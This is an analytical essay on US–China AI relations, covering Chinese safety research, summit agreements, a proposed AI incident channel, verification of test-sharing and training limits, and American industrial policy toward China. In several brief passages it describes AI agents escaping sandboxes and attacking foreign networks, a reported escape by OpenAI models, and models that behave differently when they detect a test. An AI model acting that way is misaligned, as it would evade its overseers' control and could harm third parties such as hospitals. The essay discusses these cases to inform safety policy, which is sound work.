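Chinese researchers are publishing more on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI's 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI's May 2024 report counted nearly 15 a month. The growth is probably real, although comparing two single months can mislead. AI research of every kind has also expanded, so safety's share of the total may not have risen.

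Most of the papers also come from outside the companies that build frontier models. Of the 28 main research groups that Concordia identified, 20 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab helped write about one paper in ten. Independent researchers have few full-time jobs to go to, and Nick Corvino writes in ChinaTalk that they have "basically no money".

A paper from Tsinghua University cannot show how many chips DeepSeek gives its safety team, whether Alibaba has ever delayed a model because of a test, or how Moonshot watches the agents that write its code. The outside evidence on company practice is rather discouraging:

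- The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results for that particular model, and only nine had them by launch, as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays.
- In 2024 a number of companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish how they would handle severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.
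- DeepSeek did not join a second round of Chinese safety commitments, which developers made in 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment describes this body as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries.

The SemiAnalysis figure may make Chinese developers look worse than they are, because it goes back to 2021, when few companies anywhere published such tests. Developers could also have kept results private, including results from tests the CAC requires.

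Safety practices at Chinese AI companies may be improving. Concordia's newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that ByteDance had set up a safety department, that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

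DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models and let Concordia publish the results on 26 November. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings and that the two agreed the fee in advance. Like any paid auditor, Concordia still has a reason to keep its client happy. The "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August, in which case the public could have been using it for three months before the assessment came out.

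## What have the two governments agreed on AI, and what could they agree on?

The United States and China have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold official talks about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have not publicly agreed to test or limit any AI system. The most realistic next steps are sharing test methods and warning each other of accidents, because these require the least trust.

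### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments signed general statements on AI before they held bilateral talks on it. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly.

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Sun Chenghao calls the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step" in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Biden administration left office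 without holding a second round.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither country was planning to let a computer launch its missiles. It also leaves out much of the danger, since a president with ten minutes to respond could still order a launch because an AI warning system wrongly reported an attack. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries instead go through those systems step by step and decide where AI is too risky.

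After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, both sides said they would cooperate on AI. In Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

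### What both sides wrote down

The September 2026 summit in Washington produced the most concrete texts so far. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version. The two match closely on the dialogue and the incident channel but differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice (*China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, Xinhua, 2026).

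That dispute matters little in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious about a more important American claim. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, which is a recommendation, not an agreement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that included the agreement on military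 decisions.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In both written records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | The same | Yes |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Next exchange by November | Next round in November | Yes |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" | Yes |
| Name of the technology, September 2026 | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice | No |
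| Military decisions, November 2026 | Humans always involved (Bessent, in an interview) | AI always under human control (Xi, in general terms) | No |

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but he spoke first of "any" military decisions and then of "major military actions". Since about 1980, American warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The first wording would forbid such automatic fire, but the second probably would not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

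The two governments also disagree about what the talks are for. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump and Xi repeated these positions in Shenzhen, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

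### Has the dialogue met?

The public record shows only one meeting on AI between US and Chinese officials under Trump. China's commerce ministry said the first exchange on AI took place during the eighth round of trade talks, just before the September summit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led those talks in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The incident channel announced a few days later seems to be the main result.

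They left the details for November. A Chinese negotiator said time had been too short to settle them in September, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post lists three aims for the next round:

1. Agree what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
2. Settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it doesn't.
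3. Give other countries a larger part in the discussion.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to give a date, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still pending. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a session or published any result. The leaders' December meeting in Miami gives their officials a reason to produce a result.

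### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese security officials would see an attack coming from American servers. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington could help, but only if three things are already in place.

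The first is a named office on each side, with staff on duty at all hours who can reach both the developer and senior officials. EconoTimes notes that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel.

The two governments also need to agree on which incidents to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which are serious enough. An AI agent that escapes and reaches foreign computers is an obvious candidate. A model that tries to escape during a test and fails is a harder case, because reporting it would reveal something about an unreleased system. Translation could also cause confusion, because officials might read a list of "安全 incidents" as covering safety, security or both.

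Finally, the people at each end of a hotline must be used to answering it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. The history of US–China hotlines strongly supports this view.

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for about 12 hours. The two countries agreed to set up a military hotline in 2008, but it didn't solve the problem. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that when the Americans used hotlines to China, the phone rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

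The equipment worked in these cases, but Chinese officers often lack authority to speak before the leadership has decided what to say. Beijing has also cut off military contacts to show displeasure, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists also think hotlines encourage American ships and planes to take more risks near China. This objection applies less to AI, because promising to report one's own accidents doesn't make it safer to provoke the other side.

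Routine messages have worked better. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed around the clock. Between 2011 and 2023, Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty, mostly about ordinary movements of missiles and bombers. China has given the United States similar notice at least once, in September 2024, before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific. The Pentagon welcomed the notice.

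An AI channel could copy the routine, with the two offices exchanging a test message every week and using the channel for small matters, such as a newly discovered way to bypass models' safeguards. A separate military agreement may also help. In September, China announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

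A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose might also send a prompt message calling the attack an accident, so the sender would need to offer evidence, such as the agent's logs or help in shutting the agent down.

### Proposals ranked by the trust they need

A promise is easiest to verify when one government can check it without entering the other's laboratories. By that standard, the main proposals rank as follows, from the least trust required to the most.

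| Proposal | What verification would require | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Almost nothing, since each side can try the tests itself | Dangerous knowledge in the tests; weaknesses of a developer's own models |
| Send incident notices | Developers' logs, though these can't prove that nothing went unreported | Unrepaired software flaws; abilities of unreleased models |
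| Keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Attacks on safeguards; audits of how companies guard weights and screen customers | Security systems; customers' identities |
| Limit training | Counts of chips; access to data centres; records of training | Model weights, data and methods; military projects |

**Test methods.** At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan suggested that experts compare ways to test for loss of control, including in models that behave differently when they notice a test. He also suggested discussing how to build sandboxes (isolated test environments) that models cannot escape, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). American developers would benefit too, since OpenAI's models escaped from one in 2026. Each side could describe its method but keep the exact questions private, so that developers could not train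 their models to pass.

A method for showing that a chatbot is reliable might also lead an army to trust its targeting software, a risk that Stafford and colleagues' model predicts. Tests for biological weapons skills or escape attempts carry less of this risk than general tests of reliability.

**Incident notices.** Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", in which the two sides start by sharing a little information, perhaps about incidents that are already public, and add more over time. This avoids a long negotiation over what each must disclose. A partial warning system is better than none, even though this one lets each side hide its most embarrassing accidents.

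Either government can tell the other only about accidents it knows of. Congress has not required AI developers to report accidents to the federal government, and New York's law gives them 72 hours to report, which would be far too long if an agent were spreading through foreign networks. Stronger domestic reporting rules would therefore make the channel more useful, and either country could adopt them without the other's agreement.

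The two governments could agree to keep AI models from non-state actors, since neither gains if a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

Open-weight models are the first obstacle to an agreement. Washington would probably want Beijing to stop Chinese companies from publishing models with dangerous capabilities. Beijing might see this as a demand to give up the products that have won its companies many foreign users. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that open models also help defenders, as one did when his company came under attack.

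Open models are easy to check once they are released, but by then anyone can download them, so a useful agreement would need tests before release. Chinese testers would also need access to closed American models. A third country that both sides trust, perhaps Singapore, could run the same tests on models from each. It would have to protect the results, because they would reveal each model's weak points.

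**Limits on training.** A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain size. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 30,000 H200 chips a little over three months if they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. Such a cluster would draw roughly 40 megawatts. Satellite images could show the building but not whether the chips inside were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, and a developer could try to hide a run by splitting the work among several sites.

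Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips had done. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposes a method with three steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run.
3. Inspectors pick some chips, rerun small parts of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints.

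The rerun would need the model's weights and data, so it would have to take place on a machine that both sides trusted to reveal only whether the results matched. Nobody has built such a system for rival governments. China's distrust of American chips is another obstacle. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials would be even more suspicious of American chips that kept records for inspectors.

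The two countries' interests also differ. A limit on computing power would bind American developers first, because they have far more of it, but it would also stop China from catching up by building larger models. Any fixed limit would become less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the US government, told the Brookings audience that arms control is the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He would start with standards and principles.

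Lewis is probably right about the next year or two, but the politics could change quickly after an accident. RAND's *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (May 2026) plans for cooperation that may only become possible later. Such planning has been useful before. People had suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow for years before the two governments agreed to one in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

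### What unofficial talks can contribute

Track 2 dialogues can test ideas that officials would find risky to raise. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. They have also published three reports on terminology, which an incident channel needs. Sun suggests that experts in such dialogues discuss extending the 2024 principle on human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems.

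Scientists have gone further than officials. In March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

These experts can't make commitments on anyone's behalf, and people who attend such meetings have an interest in saying that the meetings work. Chan also stresses that official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that their leaders approve. Track 2 groups are therefore most useful when they have a draft ready for officials who want one.

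### How rivals shared the idea of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting them off. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962 the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear it. The Soviet Union later adopted its own controls, though it might have done so anyway.

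In the 1990s Chinese officials reportedly asked for help with such locks, but the Clinton administration refused because the details could reveal too much about American warheads. The Americans had told the Soviets what the locks did and why they were useful, but the Chinese seem to have wanted to know how to build them.

AI developers could make the same distinction. An American laboratory could explain how it limits an agent's access to other computers without handing over its code. But unlike adding a lock to a bomb, training a model to follow instructions reliably could make it a better weapon. Methods for containing and monitoring models are therefore safer to share than methods for training them.

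A 1971 treaty is an even closer precedent for the incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They agreed to this during the Cold War, with thousands of warheads aimed at each other. It helped that the promise covered a narrow set of incidents and that each side badly wanted to be told about them.

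### Does China want safety or relief from controls?

Sceptics in Washington suspect that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to loosen export controls. They have some evidence. China complained about American restrictions in Geneva, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September. The first AI exchange also took place as part of trade talks, led by tariff negotiators. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

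But Beijing can want both safety and chips. So far it appears to have gained little relief from chip controls through the AI dialogue. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent then said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. Sceptics would have a stronger case if Washington dropped a control in return for another round of talks. Washington could make such a deal less likely by moving the incident channel from the Treasury to an office that doesn't negotiate trade.

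Chinese critics make the opposite complaint, that Washington talks about safety while trying to hold China back. Xiao argues that treating China only as a rival leaves less room to work on shared dangers. 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive" circles on 16 November, after the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine other countries. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead.

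Some Americans defend chip controls as a safety measure, so Chinese officials have some reason to wonder whether other safety proposals are also meant to slow China down. However, China restricts exports too, and it wants American cooperation on AI while keeping its hold on rare earths.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies embargoed exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the years when the two superpowers set up their hotline and signed the accident agreement. Neither measure required ending the embargo or trusting the other side's motives, and both would be worth having even if the rivalry never ended. Warnings about runaway AI agents could likewise be useful to Washington and Beijing even if their rivalry continues.

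## Should the United States organise its national policy around competition with China?

Competition with China is a good reason for some American policies, such as securing minerals and building chip factories, but it would be a poor guide to policy as a whole. It is least useful on AI safety, because much of the danger comes from America's own models. People who want to put China at the centre of policy also have different goals. Some want to strengthen American industry, some to slow China down, and some to reach AGI first. The case for strengthening industry is much better than the case for racing to AGI.

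### What it would mean in practice

ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (March 2026) proposes judging economic measures aimed at China by whether they hurt China's strategic industries without harming American firms. If the whole government applied this test, the effects would go well beyond trade.

| Policy | If organised around China | What Washington has done |
|---|---|---|
| Research | More money, mainly for chips, materials, robotics and AI | Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half; Congress refused most of the cut |
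| Subsidies | Long-term support for strategic industries | Grants for chip factories; government stakes in Intel and MP Materials |
| Trade | High barriers to Chinese goods and low ones to allies' goods | Tariffs on Chinese goods, but also on Japanese, South Korean and European ones |
| Immigration | Recruit the best engineers from everywhere and screen for spies | In 2025, a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers |
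| Allies | Shared export controls and supply chains | Pax Silica, alongside tariff disputes with many of its members |
| AI regulation | Fewer rules, or stricter security and testing, depending on the adviser | Voluntary federal testing; binding laws in several states |

The US government talks about competing with China more consistently than it acts on that goal. Its cuts to research and its tariffs on allies' exports probably help China. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

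ITIF considers this a failure of political will. Its *National Economic Power Industry Series* (2026), made up of 19 reports with nearly 200 recommendations, ends by calling for "national economic power capitalism". ITIF would redesign schools, research funding, trade agreements and regulation to support the industries that give a country leverage over its rivals.

### The case for strengthening American industry

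Companies don't bear the full cost of depending on China. A carmaker that buys the cheapest magnets saves money every year, but if Beijing stops the exports, the carmaker's workers and suppliers, and perhaps the armed forces, lose too. Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, says in *Without Fundamental Policy Change US Risks Losing Techno-Economic-Trade War With China* (2026) that markets will produce the industries national power requires "only by chance". He adds that Washington already accepts this reasoning when it buys weapons.

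Waiting can also be expensive. In their November report on Chinese AI models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee recall the case of the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it.

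CSIS made the most practical proposals for American industry in its January 2026 study. It wants Washington to:

- set up a Technology Dexterity Fund, which would combine money from the Defense and Commerce Departments, private investors and allies;
- direct science funding from the CHIPS and Science Act towards weak points such as minerals and machine tools, with deadlines for results;
- put enforceable time limits on permits for mines and infrastructure;
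- pay for shared pilot production lines, where companies can learn to manufacture what laboratories have invented;
- restrict imports from companies that sell below cost or use coercive licences, instead of banning whole sectors.

CSIS paid for the study from its general funds and reports no direct sponsor. Those funds include donations from defence companies and foreign governments, and some of these donors could benefit from the proposals. However, the proposals address a real weakness, since American companies often invent things that others learn to make cheaply.

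### What the CHIPS Act achieved

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the best recent test of American industrial policy. It provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, as well as tax credits. TSMC received $6.6 billion and began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024. Within a year it was producing Nvidia's Blackwell chips there, although the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel won the largest award, nearly $8 billion, but has delayed its new Ohio factories until at least 2030.

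It is hard to say how much of this the subsidies caused. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the act passed, though it was hoping for help. It raised its planned investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, when Trump was threatening tariffs on chips. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, put the extra cost of TSMC's Arizona chips at 5 to 20 per cent. AI chips sell at such high margins that this seems a modest price for some protection against a blockade of Taiwan.

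Congress funded the research half of the act much less fully. The act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress provided about $9.1 billion, less than the year before. Fear of China seems to persuade Congress to pay for factories, which bring jobs to particular districts, more easily than for research.

Critics of industrial policy point to failures such as Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 owing the government about $500 million. Supporters reply that the Energy Department office that backed Solyndra also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it nine years early. The reply is fair, because a lender that never loses money is probably backing projects that private banks would have funded anyway.

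Capture by industry is harder to avoid. In August 2025 the government converted grants it had not yet paid out into a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, and that same month agreed to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China. A government that profits from a company's sales has a reason to regulate it lightly. CSIS's fund would make more investments of this kind, so it would need managers who were independent of both the companies and the regulators.

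Agencies also need enough civil servants to meet time limits on permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps* reports that federal permitting staff has fallen by 20 to 30 per cent since the beginning of 2025. Overworked officials with a strict deadline may approve projects hastily, and opponents could then delay those projects in court.

### The case for slowing China

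ITIF supports most of this domestic programme but thinks it will not be enough. ITIF argues that American budgets and politics can't match Chinese subsidies, and that competition in advanced industries is mostly "win-lose". A company that makes chips or aircraft must spread huge fixed costs over many sales, so every market it loses to a Chinese competitor leaves it less money for the next generation of products. ITIF makes more than 100 recommendations for slowing China, including limiting its access to American research and finance, moving allied production out of China, and helping American companies compete with Chinese ones in other countries.

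Describing competition with China as win-lose fits airliners, because only a few companies in the world can make them profitably, but it fits medicines and AI models much less well. American patients benefit from Chinese cancer drugs, and American companies save money by using Chinese open-weight models. Policymakers who counted every Chinese success as an American loss would overlook these gains.

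ITIF is sceptical of export controls, the tool Washington uses most. It argues that China can make its own substitutes more easily than the Soviet Union could, and that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research. Its main example is Huawei, whose share of the world telecoms equipment market rose from 29 per cent in 2018 to 31 per cent in 2024, after Washington cut it off from American suppliers. American companies such as Intel and Qualcomm lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

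ITIF's figures leave out Huawei's losses. Huawei's smartphone business collapsed, and its total revenue fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2021 and was still slightly below its 2020 level in 2024. The controls therefore held back Huawei's growth for several years but did not destroy the company, and they encouraged it to develop its own chips and operating system.

ITIF would allow a new control only if the government were certain that China could not get similar technology at home or from another country. That standard supports controls on the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML makes. It gives less support to controls on weaker AI chips, for which Huawei offers a substitute. ITIF also wants American companies to keep selling to China wherever possible. Technology companies are among ITIF's regular donors, and those with Chinese customers would benefit from this advice, though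 it may still be right.

Even ITIF expects only modest results. It thinks the West could have done much more 20 years ago but can now, at most, stop helping Chinese firms and slow their expansion abroad.

Slowing a rival's chip industry can benefit a third country more than the United States. In a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling memory chips below cost. Prices rose, American computer makers paid more, and South Korean companies such as Samsung took much of the market. American chip companies did regain the world lead in the early 1990s, but largely because of Intel's processors.

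### Retaliation and allies

China can retaliate far more effectively than Japan could. During Trump's first trade war, China cut its purchases of US crops, and the US government paid American farmers about $28 billion in compensation. In 2025, China's export controls on rare earths helped it win lower tariffs.

Competition with China can also hurt US allies. On 30 September 2025, the day after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers on several continents began to run short of simple chips that cost a few cents each. The Dutch had their own reasons for acting, but the episode showed how quickly a dispute between two governments can stop factories elsewhere.

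Supporters of a tougher policy reply that Beijing will use its leverage whether or not Washington provokes it. China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010 in a dispute unrelated to chip controls. This is a good argument for building alternative supplies, but it also suggests that Washington should build them before escalating.

ITIF says US allies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off if nobody sold China the technology it lacks, but each gains by selling while the others refuse. During the Cold War, a committee of 17 countries called COCOM coordinated restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc, and ITIF wants a new version for China.

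ITIF blames allies, including Canada, for making separate deals with Beijing. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to reduce its tariffs on Canadian canola. But Canada did this after a year of American tariffs and Trump's suggestions that it become the 51st state, and allies have little reason to give up Chinese customers for a country that taxes their exports. In *The Future of American Economic Power*, Harrell (2026) expects that power to depend partly on how far other countries resist Trump's ambitions. Harrell worked on economic policy in Biden's White House, so one would expect him to criticise Trump, but Canada's deal supports his view.

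### Chinese researchers in America

ITIF also wants American universities and laboratories to pass less knowledge to China. The danger is real. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets while building a business in China. In June, witnesses told Congress that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Others at the hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

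Broad measures could seriously harm the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research showing that 47 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. At American institutions, researchers with Chinese first degrees slightly outnumbered those with American ones. If many of them left, the United States would lose some of its best AI researchers to China.

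The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows how this can happen. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding his links to China, and dropped the case a year later. When Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers. Earlier, in 1955, the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen on suspicion of communism, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

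Supporters reply that a few thefts can be worth more to China than many honest researchers are to America. That could be true of a frontier model's weights or the design of a new chip. But companies can protect these by restricting and recording access to them, which works against spies of any nationality, including any Americans recruited by Chinese intelligence.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

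In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that America must be the "first mover", and compared the effort to the space race.

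If AGI is close and would bring a decisive strategic advantage, it's reasonable to think a government should not leave it to private companies. Officials could obtain land and electricity faster, and better protect the model's weights from foreign spies. A single project might also be safer than several. American AI companies are mostly racing one another, and a government that merged their efforts could slow down without being overtaken by another American company.

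The commission's proposal would not do this, because it would pay the existing companies to go faster. They hardly need the money, since Amazon alone invested more than twice as much in 2025 as the original Manhattan Project cost (about $2 billion, or between $30 billion and $40 billion today). The proposal's goal is also vague. Unlike the atomic bomb, AGI has no agreed test, so it would be hard to know when the programme had succeeded.

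The proposal also assumed that China was in the race, and there is little public evidence of that.

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade with China, so its members have a mandate to look for dangers. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the AGI proposal, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. He later joined the State Department, where he launched Pax Silica. The commission has continued to focus on AI. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every stage of AI from chips to models, and lists AI, chips and data security as the main subjects of its 30 recommendations.

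Washington has adopted parts of the idea. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission is meant to give scientists better AI tools and data, and does not set AGI as a goal.

### Does giving up regulation bring security?

Many who want to race also want fewer safety rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, so American readers may wonder about his position, but his argument rests on public evidence that anyone can check. He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation achieves it. In his view, it can do so only if three things are true:

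1. Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

**A lasting lead**

Abiri cites a site where users vote on which model gives the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on that site fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted almost 12 times as much private investment. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024.

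These figures exaggerate how quickly the American advantage disappears. Two models that both score close to full marks on an old test will look equal even if one is much better at harder work. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, American companies usually had a better model by the time China matched their previous record-setting one, so the United States has kept its lead.

Even so, Abiri is right that deregulation gains only a little time. If every American developer had to wait 30 days for government testing before releasing a model, the wait would use up 7 to 33 per cent of America's usual lead of 3 to 14 months. If developers kept training their next models during the wait, each release would come a month later, but the delays would not add up from year to year.

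China provides Abiri's best evidence that regulation need not stop a country from competing in AI. Since August 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months. Chinese companies still narrowed the gap with America while subject to these rules. The rules burdened developers, but they applied to public services, so developers could continue their research.

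His other examples are more mixed. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision later raised more money than their peers, but the regulator had chosen promising companies. The median time for American drug reviews fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after new laws took effect, partly because fees from companies paid for more reviewers. This suggests that AI testing can be faster if the government hires enough testers. Abiri also accepts that bad rules can be very expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

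Abiri argues that deregulation weakens security because it makes cyberattacks easier in the near term, helps people make biological weapons in the medium term and leaves governments unable to control AGI in the long term. Because AI spreads quickly, a country that rushes out a dangerous ability may soon face others with the same ability. This argument is convincing for models that developers release, but less so for models that a company or government keeps private.

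Anthropic's Mythos model shows that even a short lead can be valuable in computer security. But Anthropic kept that advantage by restricting the model, which a cautious regulator would have wanted.

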